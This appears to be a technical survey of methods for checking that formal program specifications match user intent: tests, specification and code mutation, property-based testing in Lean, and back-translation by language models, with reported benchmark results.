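A single test would have revealed the problem with Astrogator's query for creating a file. The test would check whether the query accepts a program that overwrites an existing file. Supporters of testing want every specification tested this way, ideally before anybody writes the code.

### Testing before any code exists

Kemmerer (1985), in *Testing Formal Specifications to Detect Design Errors*, argued that specifications should be tested like programs. Engineers at the time built verified systems in stages. They wrote a few critical requirements as formulas, such as a rule that information must not flow to people with a lower security clearance. They then wrote a high-level specification, more detailed ones if necessary, and finally the code, and proved that each level agreed with the one above it. But a specification could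 meet every critical requirement and still prevent the system from doing what its users needed. Designers usually discovered this only after they had started on the code. They then had to go back up to the high-level specification, change it and redo proofs, which Kemmerer called the "yo-yo" effect.

Kemmerer's example is a database for a university library. Its critical requirements include that nobody may borrow more than a fixed number of books and that no copy may be both on loan and available. One test involves an author who has published three books, two of which the library has. A user who searches the library for that author's books should get those two titles.

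Kemmerer checked this by symbolic execution, which means working through the specification with symbols instead of particular values. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ stand for any three different books by the author, with only b₁ and b₂ in the library. The specification defined the answer as the titles of all books by that author, which gives

{title(b₁), title(b₂), title(b₃)}

The expected answer is {title(b₁), title(b₂)}, so the test fails. The specification lacked the condition that a book must be in the library. A proof of the critical requirements would not have revealed the omission, because none of those requirements concerns the lists that users ask for.

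A specification usually permits many different programs. Kemmerer called a desired result valid if every permitted program gives it, satisfiable if at least one does, and unsatisfiable if none does. Symbolic execution can show that a result is valid. Translating the specification into an ordinary program and running it is easier, but this tries only one of the permitted programs, so a successful test shows only that the result is satisfiable. The translation also has to limit the library in Kemmerer's example to a fixed number of books, such as 40, because a program can't loop through an unlimited number. Symbolic execution has neither limitation, but it is laborious. While working by hand through five steps of borrowing and returning books, Kemmerer found that the formula for an early step had lost a fact that a later step needed.

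### The dispute over executable specifications

Nobody would have to translate a specification if its language could run on a computer in the first place. Hayes and Jones argued against such languages in 1989. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarises their objections before replying to them:

- A language that a computer can run is less expressive, and it pushes authors to describe how to compute a result as well as what the result should be.
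- Proving a general property of a specification is much more powerful than trying individual cases.
- Programmers may copy the specification's method even if it is a poor one, and the specification may settle on one result where several would do.
- It is harder to prove that a program matches an executable specification, because the two may organise their data differently.

Fuchs thought that incorrect software was a more serious problem than limited expressiveness. People who are uncomfortable with formulas can still run an executable specification to see whether it behaves as they want. Fuchs also rewrote Hayes and Jones's own examples in a logic programming language, with little change to their structure. Their specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input. A computer can run this by generating permutations until it finds one that is in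 order. Their specification of the greatest common divisor of I and J requires that the result divides both and that no larger number does. To run it, Fuchs only had to limit the search to numbers up to I, since no divisor of I is larger than I.

Specifications like these are slow to run. A list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800 permutations, so the sorting example is useful only for short lists. The objection about settling on one result still applies to de Moura's proposal to use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification. If such a program lists the elements that two arrays share in one particular order, proving exact equality would require the verified program to list them the same way, even if the user doesn't care which order it uses.

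More recent methods supply both an input and an output, and check only whether the specification allows that pair. This requires less than full execution because they don't have to search for the output. Checking a pair can still be difficult if the specification refers to every number or every possible list.

### Testing against examples

Suppose a set of tests T contains pairs (i, o), where o is a correct output for the input i. Write φ(i, o) if the specification allows that output for that input. The specification is sound on these tests if

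φ(i, o) holds for every (i, o) in T.

To measure completeness, take the same inputs and alter the outputs so that they are wrong. Let T₁ be the set of altered pairs and T₂ the set of those that the specification rejects. Then

completeness = |T₂| / |T₁|

A specification that allows everything is perfectly sound but scores 0 for completeness.

These definitions come from *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024), which adapted them from work by Endres and colleagues the same year. Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions for ordinary programming problems. They checked that the reference program satisfied each postcondition on every test, then measured how well the postcondition rejected faulty versions of that program, also written by a language model. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri reports that the postconditions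 also caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects.

Endres and colleagues had to run each postcondition, which is impossible for many specifications in languages such as Dafny. A computer can't check a statement about every whole number by trying them all. Lahiri therefore uses the verifier to test the specification symbolically:

1. Keep the routine's specification and delete its code.
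2. Write new code that fixes the inputs to the values in the test and returns the correct output.
3. Run the verifier. If the proof succeeds, the specification accepts the correct output.
4. Replace the output with an altered one and run the verifier again. If the proof fails, count the altered output as rejected.

The last step is not fully reliable, because a verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement. Lahiri takes this step only if the verifier has already accepted all the correct outputs. The two proofs then differ in a single value, so a failure probably means the specification rejects the altered output.

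One specification that Lahiri tested, which also appears among MutDafny's examples, is for finding the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote it, and experts who graded a collection of such specifications as wrong, weak or strong had labelled it strong. Its two postconditions require that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that no element occur in the result twice. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5].

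| Output | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Both numbers occur in both arrays |
| [4] | Yes | Nothing requires 5 to be there |
| [5] | Yes | Nothing requires 4 to be there |
| [6] | No | 6 is missing from the second array |

The specification is sound on this test because it accepts [4, 5]. Lahiri's tool makes up to five altered outputs for each test by dropping an element or inserting a random one. If the specification accepts only [4] and [5] out of five altered outputs, its completeness is 3/5, or 0.6, the score Lahiri reports. The first postcondition should state that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. The specification would then reject any output with a missing or extra element, and score 1.

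The tool changes only one element at a time, so it did not produce the empty list as an altered output for this test, but [4] and [5] expose the same fault. The score depends on which alterations are chosen. If all five had inserted an element, the faulty specification would have rejected them all and scored 1.

Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Nearly all the specifications that experts had labeled strong scored above 0.66, and all those they had labeled weak scored below it. But two more of the specifications labeled strong turned out to be weak. One was for a routine that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, and it required only that the result be no smaller than any of the differences. For the list [1, 5], it would accept 1,000. The other was for a routine that removes one array's elements from another, and it would accept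 an empty result.

In three other cases, the specification rejected a supposedly correct output because somebody had made a mistake when copying the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. Tests are another record of the intent and can also be wrong, so a failed test shows only that the test and the specification disagree.

The tool couldn't check 89 of the specifications. It couldn't read many of them because its method of reading Dafny files was too simple, and better engineering would fix that. Others were hard for the verifier. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to consider every possible divisor up to 96, and it doesn't do this without help.

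### Tests that should fail

When one Dafny routine calls another, the verifier uses the called routine's specification, not its code. An ordinary test that calls a routine and asserts something about the result therefore tests the specification. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, used this to check the work of language models. They took 110 Dafny programs, averaging about 23 lines of code, and removed the specifications and everything that helped the proofs, leaving the code, a description in ordinary language and the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel to restore the missing parts, using the verifier's error messages to repair failed attempts. They succeeded on 108 programs, or 98.2 percent, after two attempts on average.

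One of the programs looks for a value in an array and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. Positions start at 0, so a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] may return 0 or 3. In different attempts, Claude produced three specifications for it:

- A specification that was too weak had conditions for a result of −1 and for results of 0 or more, but none for other negative numbers. The program could have returned −7 for any search. Every test failed, because the verifier couldn't rule out such results.
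- The correct specification also required the result to be at least −1 and less than the array's length.
- A specification that was too strong added that the result must be the first position where the value occurs. For the search above, this allows only 0. The test "the result is 0 or 3" still passed, because 0 is one of the two.

To find specifications that are too strong, Faria and colleagues add negative tests, which should fail. For this search, the verifier should be unable to prove that the result is 0, because 3 is equally acceptable. If the verifier can prove it, the specification wrongly rules out 3.

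Faria and colleagues compared the models' specifications with experts' specifications and found that 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. The other four required more of the program than the descriptions did. One was the search specification, and the other three had preconditions that allowed inputs the descriptions excluded, so the program had to handle those inputs too. For instance, one specification allowed an empty array, although the description required at least one element. The code happened to meet the extra requirement in each case, so the proofs still succeeded. Negative tests caught all four errors, and Claude then corrected them.

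The ordinary tests also caught flawed specifications that would otherwise have passed. Faria and colleagues examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts and found 7 in which the code met the specification but failed the tests, because a postcondition was weak or missing. But the models could read correct code, which made their job easier than starting from a description alone. Reading the code may also explain the four errors, since a model can mistake what the program happens to do for what the user asked for.

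### IronSpec's sanity checker

A test author has to think of the right cases. IronSpec, the testing framework by Goldweber and colleagues, starts with a check that requires no test cases, code or proof. Its sanity checker looks at the text of a Dafny specification and raises flags:

| Severity | Reason for the flag |
|---|---|
| High | No postcondition depends on any input |
| High | No postcondition restricts any output |
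| Medium | The postconditions restrict only part of the output |
| Low | The postconditions depend on only part of the input |

A high flag almost certainly means that something is wrong. For a sorting program, the specification "the output is in order" would get a high flag because it doesn't mention the input. A medium or low flag is only a hint, since what the postconditions leave out may not matter.

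Goldweber and colleagues found ten errors in verified systems, five using the sanity checker and five using the small proofs and specification mutants described below.

| System | What it is | Errors | What revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | A solver for logical formulas | 2 | Sanity checker |
| Eth2.0 | A formal specification of Ethereum | 1 | Sanity checker |
| AWS Encryption SDK | An encryption library | 2 | Sanity checker |
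| QBFT | A protocol for agreeing on blocks in Ethereum | 3 | Small proofs |
| Distributed Validator | A protocol for running one Ethereum validator on several machines | 1 | Specification mutants |
| daisy-nfsd | A file server | 1 | Specification mutants |

The errors in the Amazon library were in the specifications of its two main functions, Encrypt and Decrypt. Each function returns a structure with many fields, and the postconditions restricted only some of them. Either function could have returned a single zero byte for every message and still met its specification. The library's code appeared to be correct. To confirm that the specification was at fault, Goldweber and colleagues wrote deliberately wrong code and showed that it still passed verification. The errors matter because programmers use the library as a reference when they build versions in other languages.

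### Small proofs as tests

A flag doesn't show what a specification wrongly allows. For that, Goldweber and colleagues write small proofs about particular inputs and outputs, and they distinguish four kinds by what each sets out to prove:

- Usefulness: the precondition accepts an input that the program should handle.
- Correctness: the postcondition rejects a particular wrong output.
- Provability: the precondition rejects an input that it should exclude, or the postcondition accepts a correct output.
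- Counterexample: the specification gives the wrong verdict on a particular case.

Given the input [42, 1, 500], the faulty sorting specification described earlier should reject the output [42, 500], which is missing a number. The tester asks the verifier to prove that the specification rejects this output, and the verifier fails. The claim might be false, or it might be true but too hard for the verifier to prove, so the tester asks for a proof of the opposite claim, that the specification accepts [42, 500]. This proof succeeds at once, confirming that the specification accepts an output it should reject.

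Goldweber and colleagues planted errors in five small specifications and wrote 70 such proofs for them. Only 21 proofs needed help from a person, who added 1.7 lines on average. For sorting, they tried 21 proofs on ten faulty specifications. At least one proof exposed each fault, but two exposed none because their cases were too easy.

The method found subtler errors in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The specification includes a model of what a malicious computer can do. Honest computers add seals to a block when they commit to it. An attacker should be able to copy any seal it has received into a new message, but the model let it copy seals only from certain types of message. The model also wrongly let the attacker forge other computers' seals in a proposal. These two errors cancelled out, because the attacker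 could not move the forged seals to a message where they would do harm. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the first error, the proof of safety failed, and they found a sequence of steps that broke the system's main guarantee. A third error, a loose specification for the function that creates new blocks, could let even an honest computer send a full set of seals too early.

A reviewer who checked only the guarantee that QBFT's developers had proved would have missed all this, because the guarantee was reasonable and the fault was in the model of the attacker that the proof assumed.

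### Mutating the specification

If a program already has a proof, its code can help to test the specification. IronSpec makes many copies of the specification, each with one small change, and checks whether the original code satisfies any of these mutants. It has nine kinds of change, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than", or one variable with another. For a postcondition, each mutant then goes through three filters:

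1. Redundancy: IronSpec asks the verifier to prove that the original implies the mutant. If it does, the mutant is no stronger than the original. The code is bound to satisfy it, so IronSpec discards it.
2. Vacuity: IronSpec discards mutants that place no real restriction on the program.
3. Full proof: IronSpec verifies the unchanged code against the mutant and discards the mutant if the proof fails.

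A surviving mutant shows that the code meets a stricter specification than the one its author wrote. For example, the sorting specification "no number is greater than the next" can be mutated to "each number is smaller than the next". This mutant is stronger than the original, so it passes the first filter. A correct sorting program must return [2, 2] for the input [2, 2], so it fails the full proof and IronSpec discards the mutant. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the mutant, so the mutant survives. The developer must then decide whether the specification was meant to allow the behaviour that the mutant forbids. For preconditions, IronSpec reverses the first filter and looks for weaker mutants, which can show that a precondition excludes inputs the code could handle.

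For the file server daisy-nfsd, surviving mutants showed that the specification allowed two operations, reading a file's attributes and writing to a file, to always return an error. The developers already knew about this weakness but agreed that it was subtle. Goldweber and colleagues, who had no special knowledge of the system, found it in one or two hours, including time spent learning how the code worked.

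Across all the experiments, which included small specifications with planted errors, 61 mutants survived, and 13 of them were false alarms. The method can be slow on large systems because the last filter repeats the whole proof. For each part of QBFT's specification in which mutants survived, this took between 80 and 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers. Investigating each survivor by hand also takes from tens of minutes to several hours.

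### Mutating the code

MutDafny, by Amaral and colleagues, changes the code but not the specification. The changes should resemble mistakes that programmers make. Amaral and colleagues adapted 30 kinds of change from tools for other programming languages. They then read 1,475 likely bug fixes from public Dafny projects and derived ten more, including swapping two arguments and swapping neighbouring lines. With these 40 kinds of change, MutDafny made 118,458 mutants of the 794 programs. On average, the specifications rejected 82 percent of a program's mutants, excluding those that were invalid or took too long to verify. But 30,459 mutants survived, including 11,035 in routines that had postconditions.

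Many of the survivors behave exactly like the original program. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of 1 and continues while i is less than n, it usually makes no difference to replace "less than n" with "not equal to n". Testers call such a copy an equivalent mutant. No specification could reject it without also rejecting the original program, and no algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people have to sort through the survivors. The 284 survivors that Amaral and colleagues examined came from 24 randomly chosen files, with these results:

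| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Revealed a weak specification | 77 (27%) |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 (55%) |
| Unclear | 50 (18%) |

Each of the 77 useful mutants pointed to one of the five weak specifications. One was for a routine that inserts a number into a search tree, a structure that keeps numbers in order. The postcondition required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new number, so a routine that returned the old tree unchanged would have satisfied it. The common-elements specification was another, and two more had the same fault. Lahiri's tests, a quite different method, had already exposed two of these three.

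The inspection took one person eight hours. At that rate, inspecting all 11,035 survivors in routines with postconditions would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues suggest that developers use MutDafny on small pieces of new code as they write them. MutDafny takes 22 minutes on average to process a file, though most files take less.

IronSpec has fewer mutants to deal with than MutDafny because specifications are shorter than code. It can also discard many irrelevant mutants automatically, since a verifier can often prove that one formula implies another, while proving that two programs behave alike is much harder. MutDafny's surviving mutants are probably easier to understand, because each one that isn't equivalent to the original is a program that does the wrong thing and still passes verification. Both tools need a program that has already passed verification, so neither can help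 an author who is still writing the specification. Both also look mainly for specifications that are looser than the code. If the code and specification both contain a rule that nobody asked for, such as silently dropping duplicate refunds, mutants that break the rule will fail verification, and the specification will look strong even though it doesn't match the intent.

### Random testing of Lean specifications

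Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, tried symbolic testing in Lean and found it impractical, because Lean's automatic tools complete fewer proofs than Dafny's. They switched to property-based testing, in which software generates many random values and looks for one that breaks a general rule. Their system, LeetProof, has a language model write a specification and about ten tests, then checks the specification before anybody writes the code.

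One of their problems asks whether a list was originally in ascending order before somebody rotated it, moving some numbers from the front to the back. [3, 4, 1, 2] is such a list, and so is [1, 2, 3], with a rotation of zero. A draft specification had the precondition that the list contains more than one number. Its postcondition was that if the program answers "true", the list really is a rotated sorted list. For the input [1, 2, 3] and the expected answer "true", LeetProof makes three checks:

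1. Does the input satisfy the precondition? It does, because the list has three numbers.
2. Does the expected answer satisfy the postcondition? It does, because [1, 2, 3] is in order.
3. Does any other answer satisfy the postcondition? The answer "false" does, because the postcondition restricts only the answer "true".

The third check shows that a program could answer "false" every time and still meet the specification. To fix this, the author has to require the answer "true" exactly when the list is a rotated sorted list.

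When an output has only two possible values, the wrong one is easy to find. For other types of output, LeetProof tries random values and makes small changes to the correct output, since wrong answers that satisfy a specification often resemble the right one. For example, it adds a small amount to a number, or inserts, removes or changes an element of a list. Conditions that begin "there exists" are harder to test, because LeetProof must rule out every possible value to show that one is false. It looks for a limit in the formula, such as the length of a list, and if it finds one, tries every value up to that limit.

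The third check assumes that each input has only one correct output. Even the corrected common-elements specification would fail it, because [4, 5] and [5, 4] are both correct.

Feng and colleagues also applied the three checks to the specifications in VERINA and in CLEVER, another set of Lean programming problems. Other researchers treat these specifications as the right answers when they score a model's work. In VERINA, 16 of 189 specifications (8.5 percent) were defective. Twelve were too weak, and four were wrong in other ways. Testing alone found 13 of the 16, and the researchers found the rest with help from Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. In CLEVER, testing found problems with 18 of 161 entries (11.2 percent). Sixteen had weak specifications, one had a specification that may be incorrect, and one had a fault in the reference program. By the time Feng and colleagues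 published, VERINA's creators had accepted and dealt with 15 of the 16 reports, and CLEVER's had acknowledged all 18.

The tests that exposed the 13 defects in VERINA took nine minutes. Using Aristotle to check whether LeetProof's specifications were equivalent to VERINA's took about eight hours. The equivalence check found three defects that testing had missed, so it may be worth using on specifications that pass the tests.

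Testing was less effective on the specifications that LeetProof produced for 188 of the VERINA problems. A language model reviewed these first and missed seven faulty ones, of which random testing caught two. Of the remaining five, two contained a rule that the problem didn't require, such as how to settle a tie, and three were too strict in unusual cases. The random search looks for wrong outputs that a specification accepts. Finding a specification that is too strong requires a correct output that the specification rejects, but the only correct outputs available were those in the tests, and all of them satisfied the extra conditions.

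## The view that a model should translate the specification back into plain language

In back-translation, one language model describes the specification in plain language, and a second model, or less often a person, compares the description with the requirement. The main appeal is that an accurate description would include any rule that nobody asked for, such as a particular way to settle ties, which random testing rarely exposes. The method needs no program, proof or test cases.

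Language models are also fairly good at translating specifications into plain language. According to Amster and colleagues, researchers noticed in 2022 that Codex, an early OpenAI model, translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than the reverse.

### Why the describing model should not see the requirement

In a simpler method, direct judging, one model reads the requirement alongside the specification and decides whether the two match. Amster and colleagues object that a model that already knows the requirement tends to read it into the specification. If the requirement is to sort a list, the model may overlook that the specification also allows the program to return an empty list, and it may not set the requirement aside even when told to. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore never shows the requirement to the model that describes the specification in plain language.

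One of their examples is a Dafny routine called remove_front, which should remove the front element of an array a and return the rest as an array c. Its precondition is that a is not empty, and its postcondition is

a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

In Dafny, positions start at 0, and a range such as a[0..2] stops just before position 2. The left side is therefore all of a except its last element. Given [5, 8, 9], the user wants [8, 9], but the specification requires [5, 8]. The range should have been a[1..]. A routine that removes the last element would pass verification, and a reader who knows what the routine is for could easily overlook the wrong index.

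claimcheck found the error in two steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the specification and described c as a's elements from index 0 to a.Length − 1, adding that this leaves out only the last one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read this description and the requirement, but not the specification, and reported that one removes the last element and the other the first. The description was nearly too vague to help. Many people would take "from index 0 to a.Length − 1" to include the last element, and only the added remark rules this out. Nor was the first model completely blind to the intent, since the specification includes the name remove_front.

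### Clover: regenerating the documentation

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) makes back-translation one of six checks. The system takes a program, its specification and a docstring, which is a short plain-language description that serves as the requirement. In one check, Dafny verifies that the program meets the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three items from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. For back-translation, GPT-4 generates up to three new docstrings from the specification, and the check passes if a separate call to GPT-4 finds that at least one matches the original docstring.

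Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty versions of each, all of which passed verification. Clover rejected all 240 faulty versions. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it tried each check once, and 52 when it tried each check up to ten times. Back-translation alone caught far fewer errors than the opposite check, in which GPT-4 writes a new specification from the docstring and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the original. With one try, the two checks rejected these numbers of programs out of 60:

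| Programs | Back-translation | New specification from the docstring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 9 |
| Altered docstring | 42 | 57 |
| Weakened specification | 24 | 60 |
| Docstring and specification both weakened | 24 | 44 |
| Altered specification and code | 42 | 60 |

Back-translation missed 36 of the 60 weakened specifications. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the comparison step, where GPT-4 often missed that one docstring left something out unless the two contradicted each other. Extra tries made this worse because one match was enough to pass, and with ten tries the check rejected only 13 of the 60. The opposite check is stricter because Dafny does the comparison, but it rejected nine correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

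Clover also found real errors. It rejected nine of 33 programs from another research group's collection, and six of the nine were faulty. But Clover works only if the docstring and the specification each determine a single output for every input, and ordinary requirements often don't.

### Formalizing a second time

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a solver to make the comparison. If x is the requirement, F the step that turns plain language into a formula, and B the step that turns a formula into plain language, their method computes

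y = F(x), x′ = B(y), y′ = F(x′)

The solver then checks whether the formulas y and y′ are logically equivalent. If they aren't, a model reads all four texts and decides which of the three steps went wrong. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and checks again, up to three times.

They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6 performing every step, the two formulas agreed for 67 of the traffic rules at first and for 128 after repairs.

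This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the solver never compares anything with x. Suppose a rule forbids parking near a crosswalk except to let out a passenger, and y leaves out the exception. An accurate description of y also leaves it out, so y′ matches y and the solver reports them equivalent. If the second and third steps were perfect, every y would pass, however badly it misstated the rule. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect an error that affects both formulas in the same way. Comparing x with x′, as claimcheck does, could reveal the missing exception.

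Amrollahi and colleagues separately compared x with x′, using a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Across all their experiments, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16 percent of the rules that had passed the solver's check and about 29 percent of the rest. Agreement between the formulas is therefore some evidence that they are right, perhaps because rules that are hard to formalize correctly are also hard to formalize the same way twice.

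One of the researchers also judged 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's verdict, and found that the formula captured the rule in 13 of the 14 cases that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many failures come from the later translations rather than from the formula the user cares about.

### Errors that plain language hides

Comparing the two plain-language texts can also miss errors. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that turns sentences about Java programs into conditions that a computer can check. Monty translates each condition back into plain language and has a model compare the result with the original sentence clause by clause. The model gives a score from −1 to 1, and Monty requires an average of at least 0.6 across eight scores.

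One sentence says that if the index is valid when a program inserts an element into a list, the value at that index afterwards will be the inserted element. A model wrote several versions of the condition:

- One version required the index to be less than the length of the list, which wrongly excludes adding an element at the end. The back-translation mentioned this limit, and the version scored only 0.525.
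- Another version crashed if the inserted element was null, Java's marker for a missing value. Its back-translation said that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which is what the original sentence means, so it got a perfect score.

Monty found the crash only because it also runs each condition on automatically generated inputs. The English description was accurate, but English doesn't normally distinguish between two ways of testing equality.

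An ambiguous phrase can cause the same problem. "Remove duplicates" has two meanings, and a model might use the phrase to describe a specification with either one. The description then matches the requirement even if the user wanted the other meaning. A comparison also can't find a mistake that the requirement and the specification share. Amster and colleagues' benchmark excludes the Clover programs whose docstring and specification are both too weak, because the two often still agree.

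### claimcheck's experiment

Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text, to test whether back-translation improves on direct judging. The 362 Dafny pairs come from Clover's collection. The rest are competition mathematics problems with formal statements in the proof languages Lean (1,296 pairs), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

Researchers usually create mismatched pairs by altering one side of a matching pair. A judge could then score well by spotting signs of editing, without understanding either text. As a control, Amster and colleagues made 1,029 edits that preserve the meaning and counted the results as matching. In a routine that swaps two numbers, for example, they joined the two postconditions with "and". Other edits added a double negation or a condition that is always true. Dafny and Lean proved the edited texts in their languages equivalent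 to the originals. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rewrites that are valid for any statement.

Each method's score is its macro recall, the average of the percentage of matching pairs it accepts and the percentage of mismatched pairs it rejects, so a method that accepts every pair scores 50.

The two baselines each used a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first baseline's prompt contained only the requirement, the formal text and the context needed to read it. The second's also included the list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch that claimcheck gives its judge.

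| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judging with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with a judge that also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over plain direct judging and 4.2 to 6.0 points over direct judging with the list. The smaller gain is the fairer measure, because it doesn't include the benefit of the list.

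Amster and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time:

- **No description:** The judge compared the requirement with the formal text itself. This cost 2.8 to 6.0 points compared with the version whose judge sees both the description and the formal text. The result was worse than direct judging with the list in all four languages.
- **No blindness:** The describing model saw the requirement. This cost 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of mismatched pairs that the system rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.
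- **Shorter lists:** Leaving out some of the harmless rewrites changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the lists weren't simply giving away the answers.

The best evidence for the original argument is that more errors got past the judge when the describing model knew what the specification was supposed to mean.

The results for direct judging fit the argument less well. With the list, direct judging rejected good specifications more often than it approved bad ones, but if seeing the requirement makes a model too ready to agree, it should mostly approve bad ones. Most of claimcheck's gain came from accepting more of the good specifications. For Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4 percent of the 665 mismatched pairs and missed about 77, while direct judging with the list caught 95.9 percent and missed about 27. A team that wants a last check before relying on a proof might reasonably prefer direct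 judging with the list, even though it raises more false alarms.

The benefit also depends on the judge. Claimcheck scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher than plain direct judging with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 6.2 to 27.5 points higher with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored 91.4 to 94.8 by direct judging. With the list, its direct judgments came within a point of claimcheck in every language. Even without the list, they were better than claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three of the four languages, so switching to a better judge helped more than adding a back-translation. But the tests with other judges used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the formal text. The better version might still help Gemini a little.

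The benchmark may also be too easy to show a difference between strong systems. In Isabelle, 92 percent of the mismatched pairs simply state the opposite of the original, as do 83 percent in Rocq. Each formal text is a single specification or theorem statement, short enough to take in at once. Back-translation might help more with a long specification, or the description might become as hard to check as the formulas.

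### Why Mathesis found the opposite

Back-translation performed worse in an earlier comparison, reported in *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The comparison used problems from China's university entrance examination, with Lean statements that included some faulty ones written by language models. People labelled the statements as right or wrong, and DeepSeek-V3 both described and judged them.

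| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of accepted statements that are right, and recall is the share of right statements that the method accepts. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). Yu and colleagues remark that low recall means missed inconsistencies, which suggests the reverse definition, but their later discussion of precision fits this one. On this reading, direct judging accepted every right statement along with many wrong ones, while back-translation rejected half of the right ones.

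Part of the disagreement with claimcheck may come from the scoring, because F1 doesn't count correct rejections of wrong statements. Suppose 73 of every 100 statements were right. A judge that approved all of them without reading any would have a precision of 73 percent and a recall of 100 percent, the same as direct judging. Its macro recall would be 50 percent, while back-translation's would be about 70 percent. Back-translation has higher macro recall whenever more than about 60 percent of the statements are right.

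That doesn't explain why back-translation rejected so many correct statements. One likely cause is that the judge treated differences in wording as differences in meaning. Liu and colleagues had this problem with an early version of Monty, and claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites helps prevent it. DeepSeek-V3 may also have written poor descriptions. In claimcheck's experiment, weaker judges gained the most from back-translation, but they worked from descriptions by Claude Haiku 4.5.

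In a third comparison, Liu and colleagues found little difference between the methods. They measured how often each method would score a randomly chosen correct condition above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Direct judging scored 0.622 and plain back-translation 0.610. Monty's clause-by-clause comparison scored 0.659 when the judge also had information about the program and 0.618 without it.

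These results suggest that how the comparison is done matters at least as much as the translation into English. LeanScorer, which did best in the test by Yu and colleagues, doesn't use back-translation. It splits the requirement into premises and conclusions, has a model rate how well the Lean statement expresses each one, and gives the statement a score of zero if any of them has a major inconsistency.

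Monty's advantage also shrinks with better models. On a set of 96 sentences, 88.9 percent of Monty's answers were correct with Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 75.0 percent of that model's first attempts. With Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 92.6 and 90.6 percent. Monty also runs tests and sometimes declines to answer, so these gains can't all be attributed to back-translation.

### How often direct judging misses a model's own errors

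Researchers planted most of the errors in claimcheck's benchmark. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made while trying to write correct specifications. They asked models to write a Verus specification for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

To score the specifications, they needed four kinds of test. Their illustration is a program that receives a sorted array and a number k, and must return the first position of k, or −1 if k is absent:

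| Test | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20 | Accept: the array is sorted |
| Input [3, 2, 3] with k = 2 | Reject: the array is not sorted |
| Output −1 for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 24 | Accept: 24 is absent |
| Output 3 for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20 | Reject: 20 first occurs at position 1 |

The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on a test. If that fails, the evaluator turns the specification into an ordinary Rust program and runs it on the test. Many of the tests come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. GPT-5.3 Codex passed all the tests that call for acceptance on 76.6 percent of the problems, but it passed all four kinds of test on only 57.8 percent.

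Agarwal and colleagues then had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications directly. Of the 527 that compiled, the tests had found errors in 191. The model approved 49 of these, or 26 percent. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test, though some of those may contain errors the tests missed.

These figures give a macro recall of about 83, close to what plain direct judging achieved in claimcheck's experiment. Here, though, the judge was more likely to approve a bad specification than to reject a good one, as the argument for blind description predicts. The judge had also written the specifications, so it may have repeated its own misunderstandings. People who want specifications and code to have separate authors worry about the same problem.

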